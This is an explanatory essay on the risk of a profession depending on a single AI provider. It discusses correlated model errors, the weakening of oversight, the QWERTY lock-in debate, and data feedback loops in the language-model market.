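# Dependence of a whole profession on one AI provider as a systemic safety risk

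## What it means for a profession to depend on one AI provider

A profession depends on one AI provider when most of its members, or most of the institutions that employ them, do part of their work with models from a single company. A provider is a company that trains an AI model and serves it to customers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The term excludes firms that only build products on a provider's model, such as a software company that sells a contract-review tool.

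If most hospitals, law firms or banks relied on one AI provider, a fault in its model could reach all of them in the same week, and they might be badly placed to notice the fault or to stop using the product. This concern combines work from three fields. Economists have long asked why some markets end up with one supplier, financial regulators watch outside companies whose failure could stop many banks at once, and computer scientists measure whether separate AI systems make the same mistakes. Professions start from different positions. Some hospitals receive AI with Epic's patient-record software, while banks rely on many of the same models and lawyers share research tools.

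### Cloud, model and application

A doctor who dictates a visit note into an app deals only with the firm that made the app. The app passes the text to a language model, which runs in the data centre of a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists five layers in this supply chain in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025): chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, pre-trained models, and the applications that people use.

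Many applications can rest on one model because few firms can afford to train their own. The Financial Stability Board says that financial institutions must often choose between using an outside model and having no generative AI at all. Smaller software firms face much the same choice, so they adapt an existing model and sell the result. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of an app that summarises conversations between doctors and patients. A developer trains a base model on a large general dataset, and someone then trains it further on hospital data. The paper also points out that this division of labour is not harmful in itself, since it lowers costs and lets firms specialise.

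Dependence on one AI provider is hard to see when competing products use the same model. Suppose thirty firms sell drafting tools to lawyers and twenty-five of those tools call the same model. A lawyer shopping for a tool sees thirty competitors, but a fault in that model would show up in twenty-five of the products.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced real links of this kind from about 13,000 public documents. ByteDance, for example, had access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. IBM rented OpenAI's models when its clients' applications needed a larger model, so an IBM client could be using OpenAI's models without a contract with OpenAI. Across all types of supply, the paper counted 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 within two steps downstream of Anthropic, and an organisation can appear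 in both counts. There are probably more links than the paper found, because private deals leave no public document.

Faults also differ between layers, so replacing one layer doesn't protect against faults in another. OpenAI serves its models through several clouds, so a hospital can change clouds and keep the same model. This protects it against an outage at the old cloud but not against an error in the model. If the hospital instead changes models and stays on the same cloud, it avoids errors in the old model but is still exposed to an outage at that cloud.

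### Market share, lock-in and monoculture

Discussions of dependence often run together a large market share, lock-in and monoculture. They call for different evidence.

Market share is the easiest to measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and found that the largest provider had 19% of usage in July 2026. The three largest cloud companies together held 63% of the cloud market. Akimitsu used such shares to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. Model usage scored about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would score and well under the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

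That figure is less reassuring than it appears. It comes from a single platform whose customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. It also covers all uses of AI together, so a provider with 19% of the total could still hold 80% of radiology. A high share would not be conclusive either, because, as Akimitsu notes from the antitrust literature, concentration can rise simply because an efficient firm wins customers.

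Domain lock-in is a state in which most of a profession relies on one provider and switching costs are too high for most users to leave, even if something better exists. Switching costs are the money, time, retraining and risk involved in changing suppliers. A provider could serve every law firm in a country without any lock-in if the firms could move their work elsewhere in an afternoon. Lock-in is also weaker where firms multi-home, meaning they use several suppliers side by side.

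*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a crop that a single pathogen can wipe out. The term applies regardless of who owns the algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens it to cover systems that share components such as training data or an underlying model, which is the useful sense here. The opposite is polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms.

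Monoculture can exist without lock-in. If every hospital downloaded the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and ran it on its own machines, no company could cut off their access or raise the price, but the same errors would affect all of them. Lock-in can also exist with only a mild monoculture, for instance when one provider sells a profession several quite different models.

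### The chain of claims

To get from "many professionals use this product" to "this is a systemic safety risk", one needs four claims:

1. Feedback produces dominance: use of a product attracts more use until one provider leads the field.
2. Dominance produces correlated failure: failures occur together more often than independent failures would.
3. Dominance weakens oversight, so that faults last longer or go unnoticed.
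4. Remedies exist that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, correlated failure and weak oversight can occur separately, since a monopoly provider could be well inspected and still fail everywhere at once.

The feedback argument starts with a data feedback loop, in which a provider with more users collects more data, improves its product and so attracts more users. Habit and integration with existing software then make it harder for users to leave. The Financial Stability Board describes such a loop for companies with large user bases, but it also notes that good open-weight models lower the barriers for new entrants. If extra user data adds little to a model that is already good, or if rivals can get equivalent data elsewhere, the loop stalls and the rest of the argument is much weaker.

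In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a failure impairs a whole sector and not only one institution. The EU's AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes a model has such capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this can miss a smaller model embedded deep in critical infrastructure while catching a huge one that few institutions depend on. The financial meaning is the right one for a profession's dependence on a supplier, because what matters is how many institutions would fail together. Hacker and colleagues also distinguish the failure of a single widely used model from several models failing together. A second supplier helps in the first case but may not help in the second.

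### Ten institutions, one model

If ten institutions each have a 5% chance of a serious model error in a given year, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, whether they use unrelated models or the same one. Sharing a model makes their errors correlated, which widens the spread around that average.

If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* institutions fail is C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* institutions out of ten. Summing this for *k* from five to ten gives the chance that five or more fail, about 0.006%, or one year in roughly 16,000. If all ten share one model and its errors affect them all equally, either none fails or all do, so the chance that five or more fail is 5%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose a common fault hits all ten with a probability of 1%, and the rest of each institution's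 5% risk is independent of the others'.

| Ten institutions, each with a 5% risk | No failure at all | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 0.006% |
| Common fault with 1% probability, other errors independent | 66% | 1% |
| Fully shared errors | 95% | 5% |

The first column supports sharing a provider, since trouble-free years become much more common. In the second column, even a modest shared fault accounts for nearly all of the risk of mass failure.

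A shared model can make mass failure more likely even if it is better than what it replaces, as its defenders will say it probably is. If the shared model had an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, expected failures would drop from 0.5 to 0.1, but mass failure would still be about 160 times as likely as with ten independent models at 5%. Whether fewer expected failures justify the higher risk of mass failure depends on whether ten failures at once do more harm than ten spread over the years. In many professions they plausibly do, because patients or clients of one failed institution can usually go to another, but they have nowhere to go in a mass failure.

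In practice, AI models' errors are partly correlated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture against most of the charges, and accepts that fully uncorrelated algorithms are unlikely in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which models' errors correlated, more strongly among models from the same developer. The practical comparison is therefore between less and more correlation.

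Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring the difference by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Two of the institutions above would both fail the same person 0.25% of the time under independence and 5% of the time under full sharing, so full sharing gives a ratio of 20. In real datasets, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task. This is the best evidence that dominance need not lead to correlated failure, though the models tested (CLIP and RoBERTa) were far smaller than the ones professionals use now.

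### Three ways oversight may weaken

**Outsiders cannot inspect the product.** A hospital or bank often sees only the application, and the application's maker may see only what the model returns. The Financial Stability Board counts the AI supply chain among the hardest areas to assess, partly because financial institutions have limited ability to monitor AI firms. A dominant provider makes this worse if customers with no alternative lose the leverage to demand access. Hedden and Raghavan fairly reply that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes trace back to one algorithm than when they emerge from many, but someone still has to be allowed to inspect that algorithm.

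Institutions increasingly use one AI system to check another's work, but a checker with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

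Using another company's AI as a checker may only partly solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and the pattern held for a product from a second vendor. When errors are correlated, agreement can be misleading. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that several AI agents with the same base model can fail on the same input and produce a consensus that looks like confirmation.

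**The customer cannot safely stop using it.** A regulator or hospital board that finds a fault can, in principle, withdraw the product. But if staff have lost the older way of working and no substitute is ready, withdrawal may do more damage than the fault, so the product stays in use even though inspection caught the problem. This has not obviously happened in finance, where the Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that use of generative AI for critical operations appeared limited.

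### Whether the remedies are worth their cost

The usual proposals are a multi-vendor requirement (a rule or purchasing policy that obliges institutions to use, or keep ready, more than one provider), interoperability between products so that one can replace another, and direct supervision of the most important suppliers. Each has drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board warns that relying on too many providers makes an institution's systems more complex and harder to manage. And if rival models share many of their errors, a second contract improves safety less than an institution would expect for the price.

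Algorithmic monoculture may do less harm than critics assume. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in markets of that type. Hedden and Raghavan add that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so a shared algorithm affects who goes without a job more than how many people do. This argument probably does not carry over to medicine, which they leave to future work, because no similar limit applies to the number of patients a faulty model can misdiagnose.

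Evidence on the claim about feedback comes from the typewriter keyboard and the market for language models. Evidence on the effects of dominance comes from hospital records, three single-supplier failures, hiring, banking, legal research and laboratory tests of shared errors. Evidence on remedies comes from the Pentagon's move to several suppliers and the British and European rules. People on both sides of the argument can check the market data, incident reports, experiments or legal texts behind each of these ten cases.

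## The typewriter keyboard and the dispute over lock-in

Economists were debating whether feedback can trap a market decades before language models existed, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example. They call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on its early history and not only on the merits of the options. A common cause is increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In the 1980s, the economic historian Paul David and the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that increasing returns could leave a market stuck with a poor choice. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that David's keyboard example was false and that markets usually escape poor choices.

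### David's account of QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the keyboard layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, and the typist couldn't see the result without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, and rearranged its alphabetical keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

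QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and engineers were already building typewriters without typebars, which did not need the layout. Two successful makes, Hammond and Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

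David's explanation was touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Each typist who learned QWERTY made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each machine employers bought made the skill more valuable. Retraining typists was expensive, and few employers would pay for a skill that a typist could take to another firm. Changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

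David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence that the system was wrong came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a keyboard August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to David, the experiments showed that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He also wrote that a single story could not establish how much of the economy works this way.

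### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur modeled lock-in mathematically, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the best-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopter picks the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B.

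Suppose that type R gets 10 from A and 6 from B before anyone has adopted either, that type S gets the reverse, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its payoff. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5*a* | 6 + 0.5*b* |
| Type S | 6 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

At first everyone follows their natural preference. The gap between *a* and *b* then moves by one step with each arrival, up or down with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. This is a random walk. It changes character when one technology gets far enough ahead, because type R prefers B as soon as

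6 + 0.5*b* > 10 + 0.5*a*, which means *b* − *a* > 8.

For example, if A has 20 adopters and B has 28, a type R adopter gets 20 from either and is indifferent. With one more adopter of B, the same person would get 20.5 from B and so chooses it. Type S adopters already prefer B, so every later arrival chooses B and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in A's favour once A leads by more than 8. Mathematicians call these limits absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches one cannot come back.

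Arthur showed that the walk reaches one of the two barriers with probability one. With these numbers, and if adopters who face a tie follow their natural preference, getting there takes 81 adopters on average (9 × 9, by a standard result on random walks). A wins half the time from an even start, but two-thirds of the time if chance gives it an early lead of three adopters.

Chance matters much less when most people already prefer the same technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the 1989 article, gives the formula for types that arrive in unequal numbers. If 60% of adopters were type R, who prefer A, then A would win about 97% of the time from an even start. A dominant supplier may therefore owe its position to chance if adopters' preferences were evenly split, or to ordinary popularity if most of them preferred it from the start.

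Once B leads by 100 adopters in this model, even a type R adopter gets 46 more from B than from A, so a subsidy to A of less than 46 changes nobody's choice. Arthur called policy in such markets a razor's edge, because a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology can drive out the winning one.

Lock-in also requires that the benefits of adoption keep growing. If the bonus from earlier adopters stopped at 3, which a technology would reach after six adoptions, B could never overcome type R's natural preference for A, which is worth 4, and both technologies would survive. Arthur recognised this exception and also gave a historical case of coexistence. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. A data feedback loop that stalls early would likewise allow several AI providers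 to coexist.

Arthur made other simplifications that were later disputed. In his model, adopters cannot wait, and their payoffs depend only on past adoptions, so they have no reason to forecast. No company owns either technology, sets its price or pays anyone to try it.

### The typing trials

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was better and found almost none. David and others had relied on a Navy report that several major libraries and the National Archives could not supply. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International, as they described in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

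In the Navy trial, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists received extra training on QWERTY and gained 28% from a start of 29 words a minute. The Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid whatever they gained during those tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone had cut the QWERTY gain by almost half.

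Undoing that step would put the QWERTY gain near 50%, so the Dvorak typists would still be ahead. A more serious problem is that nobody can tell whether the groups were comparable, because the Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity and the Navy published no dexterity scores for the QWERTY typists. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and, by one later account, ran the experiment himself.

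Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran a more careful trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the US agency that manages federal offices and supplies. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. Strong then continued their training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. He concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching.

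Strong's trial was small, with twenty typists, and all of them already knew QWERTY. Its result is good evidence about whether an office should have switched, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. The slow retraining even fits David's account, in which typists' skills were expensive to replace. But other studies also found little in Dvorak's favour. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, and analyses of hand and finger movements found a difference of a few percentage points between the layouts, compared with the 20–40% promised in an Apple advertisement that David had quoted.

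Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced real competition. In February 1889 *The New York Times* reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout, and that a colleague had typed 129 blindfolded. This undermines the popular story that QWERTY won because the only touch typist in the country happened to use it when he won a contest in Cincinnati in 1888. It does less damage to David's account, which relied on the training of typists and never mentioned the contest. But if the best alternative was only slightly better, the keyboard is a poor example of a costly mistake. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, likewise argue that David's article left many people with two misconceptions.

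### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis would not have called QWERTY a market failure merely because something better existed. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any alternative.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
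- Third-degree: people knew, or know now, of a better outcome, and some feasible arrangement would achieve it at a cost below the benefit, yet the market does not get there.

They count only the third degree as a market failure, because only in that case could anyone have done better. In the example above, A and B are equally good overall, so lock-in to either is first-degree. A railway gauge that suits the traffic of its day but later proves too narrow is second-degree if its builders could not have foreseen the change. David's article made a claim of third-degree lock-in, since by his figures employers could have recovered the cost of retraining within days and still did not switch.

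The condition about cost makes the test hard to meet. If getting every typist and employer to change together would have cost more than the faster typing was worth, staying with QWERTY was efficient. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, made a related point in reply to Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl, two economists who had defended David. Langlois argued that a critic of the market has to show that some other institution would have chosen the standard better, and that it matters little whether people at the time knew of better keyboards.

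### Whether markets escape

The 1995 article also explains how buyers and sellers might avoid the trap in Arthur's model. It uses another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A but only 4 from B. Everyone chooses A, even though B's payoff grows faster and B would be better for a large group. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the outcome depends on what the adopters know. In one case, everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, and B is better above thirty. If all the adopters can see this and expect a hundred users, each has good reason to choose B from the start. If nobody can see it, choosing A is only a second-degree mistake.

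Suppose instead that early adopters never share in the later gains. Everyone would then rather wait, so someone has to pay the first adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis compared this to a landowner who offers the first firms in a new district long leases at low rents and recovers the money from later arrivals. The owner of a technology can similarly offer low prices or commit to reaching a certain market share. The owner of the better technology can afford a larger inducement because that technology will eventually create more value.

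They offered the videocassette recorder as a real example of escape from lock-in. Sony's Betamax format had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling recorders in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours against Betamax's two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Arthur had attributed the victory of VHS largely to luck and early gains, but the longer recording time explains it better, especially since VHS also won in Europe and Japan.

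The contest between VHS and Betamax shows that an early lead can fail to lock in a market. It is less informative about mature markets, because most households that would eventually own a video recorder had not bought one by 1977. VHS could win by attracting new buyers, without persuading many Betamax owners to replace their machines and tapes.

Arthur found that foresight can also make lock-in worse when buyers have rational expectations about other people's choices, because those who expect A to win have a reason to buy A now. Ownership can likewise weaken or strengthen lock-in, since the company that benefits from it can offer discounts too, and has an established income to pay for them.

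David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected to the critics' logic. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this test circular, because the absence of a correction proves there was no failure only if one already assumes that markets correct their failures. A change can be unprofitable for each firm alone and still benefit all of them together. He also asked why only those who doubt that markets get close to the best outcome should bear the burden of proof.

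David's objection is sound against McCloskey's question on its own, but weaker against the typing trials, which compared the keyboards directly. The two camps also disagreed less about theory than their tone suggested. David later argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis agreed that a market can depend on its history without failing. They still disagreed about how often third-degree cases occur.

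Experiments have given the sceptics some support. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how likely participants in laboratory markets were to stay with an inferior product. They found no such cases and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace." The result is evidence that people can coordinate on a better option when they can recognise it, but it is weaker evidence about professions, because a laboratory session cannot reproduce ten years of practice with one tool or the cost of rebuilding an office around another.

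Historical cases offer longer tests of lock-in, but they are hard to interpret. *Path Dependence*, an economic history encyclopedia entry, notes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one, so railways clearly have increasing returns. It is much harder to work out whether a different gauge would have repaid the cost of conversion. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have rivalled petrol cars if they had received the same development, and cited a 1970 NASA study that found a steam engine could match a conventional one on weight and fuel cost. Liebowitz and Margolis rejected a similar claim about early electric cars because, they argued, nobody can know what decades of missing research would have produced. An AI provider that never won many customers would pose the same problem, since nobody could observe how good its product would have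 become with their data.

### What each side would have to show about an AI provider

QWERTY locked typists into a layout that any manufacturer could copy. Several of Remington's early rivals did well after they adopted it, so buyers still had a choice of suppliers. Dependence on an AI provider is different because the model belongs to a company, which can keep the model's parameters and its customers' usage data to itself. But if rivals can accept the same files, connect to the same software and present much the same interface, a profession could settle on one way of working and still change providers.

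Someone who expects domain lock-in would therefore have to show that rivals cannot copy whatever keeps users from leaving. They would also need evidence that the advantages of adoption keep growing until they outweigh real differences in what users want, as a gain of 0.5 per adopter eventually outweighs a preference worth 4. A group of hospitals that preferred a competitor's model in a fair trial but stayed with their own because switching would cost too much would be better evidence than market share, which would not settle the question alone. Liebowitz and Margolis's test also requires a feasible remedy that costs less than the harm.

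Lock-in can make a profession less safe even when the chosen product is as good as its rivals. If two models are equally good and chance leads every hospital to the same one, the lock-in looks first-degree if one compares only the products and ignores the risk of mass failure. Each hospital bears only part of the harm from such a failure, so each may reasonably choose the shared model even if the hospitals together would be safer with several. If someone can foresee that risk and a remedy would cost less than the expected harm, the case is third-degree by Liebowitz and Margolis's own definition.

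Sceptics of the danger would have to show that the profession concerned can escape lock-in in practice. Unlike Arthur's adopters, AI customers can reconsider when a contract ends, which supports the sceptics' case. They could point to law firms or banks that left a leading provider when a better model appeared, or to rivals that paid such customers' switching costs. Contracts that guarantee an affordable exit would be evidence that buyers had planned ahead. But buyers who bargain well over price and quality may still give too little weight to the risk of a failure across the whole profession, because much of the damage would fall on patients and clients, who take no part in the negotiation. Sceptics would need to show that liability, insurance or regulation makes buyers take that damage into account.

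## Feedback loops in the market for language models

Arthur's model of lock-in had a single feedback loop, but an AI provider could benefit from several at once. Its revenue pays for larger training runs, its users supply data, its customers build software around its model, its product stores information about each user, and customers' staff get used to it. Some of these loops work across the whole market for language models, and others can work inside one profession.

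Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, compared the market for language models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Platform markets often began with one early leader, then went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses until only one or a few firms remained. Korinek and Vipra found that AI providers share most of the forces that made platform markets tip, or move to one dominant supplier, but that network effects are much weaker for AI. A social network is worth more to people when their friends join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people's use.

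### The cost of training

A provider pays to train a model once and can then serve each additional customer cheaply, so its cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving one customer costs $100 a year. To break even in the first year, a provider with one million customers would have to charge each of them $1,100, more than five times the $200 that a provider with ten million would need.

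Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending on leading models was roughly tripling every year. If training costs grow faster than the market, fewer firms can afford to stay in it. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

This loop works across the whole market, because a model that can check contracts can also summarise patient notes. It could leave every profession choosing among the same few companies, rather than favouring a different one in each profession.

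In a related loop within the companies' own research, a lab with a better model can use it to write code and so build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra warned that this could produce a large monopoly if a model learned to improve itself without human help. The loop has probably become stronger since 2024, because programming is now the main use for which businesses buy AI. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) used payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bills, and found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending he could assign to a department. But rivals' models write code too, so the leader extends its lead only if its internal model stays well ahead of theirs.

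Korinek and Vipra's other main concern was vertical integration, in which a company combines with its suppliers or with the firms that distribute its product. Google makes its own AI chips, and both Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software. A company that controls computing power or a popular office suite can make it harder for rival models to reach customers. Integration can also lower prices by removing a layer of profit margins. Such ties are not always permanent. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier when Korinek and Vipra wrote, but OpenAI now serves its models through several clouds.

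### Data from users

When a lawyer corrects a draft, the provider can train on the correction, which shows what a good draft looks like. Korinek and Vipra accept that this feedback loop exists but write that user data is not the main source of improvement in language models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the loop can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data adds much less than the last. A provider with ten million corrections may learn little from another million, while a provider with one million would double its data. Companies can also use computing power to generate artificial training examples, in effect replacing user data.

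The loop could be stronger inside a profession, because a specialist's corrections are harder to find or imitate than ordinary text. But the most useful records often belong to the customer. A hospital that keeps its treatment records can use them to adapt a competing provider's model. If its contract bars the current provider from training on its data, the loop doesn't start at that hospital.

### Integration, memory and habit

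The remaining loops mainly make customers slow to leave. A firm that connects a model to its document store and billing system has to retest those connections when it changes models. This seems to take little work if the firm buys the model separately. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes changing AI models as much easier than replacing the software that holds a firm's customer or staff records. It makes an exception for Google and Microsoft, which bundle AI with products that customers already find hard to leave. Bundling can have the same effect within one profession if the AI comes with specialist software, such as a hospital's patient records system.

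Stored memory is a newer barrier to switching providers. Assistants from OpenAI and Google can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a regular user gets good answers from shorter prompts and loses that advantage by moving to another product. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls memory the most potent lock-in mechanism so far and names the effect "Network Effect 2.0". The name is misleading, because one doctor's stored preferences don't help a doctor at another hospital. Memory can help a provider keep its customers, but it doesn't spread the product through a profession as QWERTY spread among typists. A shared memory might spread it within one institution. If a law firm's assistant stored the firm's house style and its clients' histories, every new lawyer would benefit from colleagues' past use.

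Brcic's case rests on argument and on his own experience with an assistant. He proposes measuring how much productivity users lose when they switch and how long they take to recover it. Both will depend on whether users can take the assistant's memory with them, which is why he recommends a legal right to export it. If a second assistant could read the exported file, users would avoid most of the lost productivity.

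Habit is the loop closest to David's account of touch typing. OpenAI wrote in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) that ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users had created a "powerful flywheel" that was bringing AI into workplaces. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Korinek and Vipra also thought that user inertia makes it vastly harder for a competitor to win customers. They added that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for two products. However, people who learn to write clear requests for one assistant can use most of that skill with another, which typists could not do when they changed keyboards. Habit could still matter a lot in a profession whose schools or employers all train people on the same product.

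### A model of the data flywheel

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, tried to work out when the data loop would turn several competing providers into one. They describe each provider's stock of useful data with the equation

d*D*/d*t* = *ηQ* − *μD*

Here *D* is the stock of data, *Q* is how much customers use the provider's model, *η* (eta) is the rate at which that use produces helpful training data, and *μ* (mu) is the rate at which old data loses its value. The first term is the gain from use and the second is depreciation.

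Suppose *Q* is 100, *η* is 0.1 and *μ* is 0.5 a year. The provider gains 10 units of data a year, and its stock settles at 20, where the annual loss (0.5 × 20) equals the gain. The stock would settle at 40 if customers used the model twice as much, and at 10 if data lost its value twice as fast.

More data makes the provider's model more capable, which attracts customers and so increases *Q*. With the values Zhang and Zhang chose, a provider's market share would rise from 25% to about 30% if its model became 10% more capable than those of three equal rivals and prices stayed the same.

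The simulations started with four providers, one of which had 10% more data than the others. When *η*/*μ* was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the four ended with equal shares. Above that, the advantage grew until one provider had the whole market. On this account, a market could tip to one provider without any unfair conduct, because providers learned from users faster than their data went out of date.

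The figure of 1.5 shouldn't be compared with any real market. Zhang and Zhang did not measure *η*/*μ*. They set its normal value at 1.2 so that it would lie below the threshold. The simulated threshold also doesn't match their own formula, under which the market tips when

(*ηQ*/*μD*) × *θ*(1 − 1/*N*) × *γ*(1 − *α*) > *δ*

*N* is the number of providers, *θ* is customers' sensitivity to a model's capability, *γ*(1 − *α*) is the effect of data on capability, and *δ* is meant to capture the forces that restore balance. Once the stock of data stops changing, *ηQ* equals *μD*, so the first term is 1 whatever the value of *η*/*μ*. With the paper's normal values, the left side is 2.5 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 0.65, or about 1.58, which exceeds the *δ* of 0.6. The formula therefore predicts a single winner in the same case where the simulations produced a stable market.

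The assumptions that each customer picks only one provider and that all customers belong to one market also push the model towards a single winner. In other simulations, research mattered at least as much as data. A provider that raised its research investment by 50% took nearly the whole market within five years. A leader that stopped research fell from a quarter of the market to almost nothing within three years.

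The equation is still useful because *η* and *μ* could differ between professions. If radiologists' corrections are unusually informative and knowledge of anatomy goes out of date slowly, the data loop could be strong in radiology even if it is weak for general office work. Someone would have to measure both rates to find out.

### Competition since 2023

OpenAI began with the kind of lead that Arthur's model predicts will end in lock-in. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google received 7%. OpenAI's GPT-4 was also clearly the best model in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

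That comparison comes from LMSYS, a public leaderboard on which people judge pairs of answers and models receive ratings like those of chess players. The chance that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), where Δ is A's rating minus B's. In September 2024 the top two models were from OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's had about a 52% chance of beating Google's. The top-ranked model also changed several times that year. Anthropic briefly held first place in March, and Google took it from OpenAI in August but lost it within about a week.

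New firms with enough money could catch up quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked third 17 months later. OpenAI meanwhile cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months. Korinek and Vipra judged that competition was close to the textbook case in which rivals undercut each other until prices barely cover costs.

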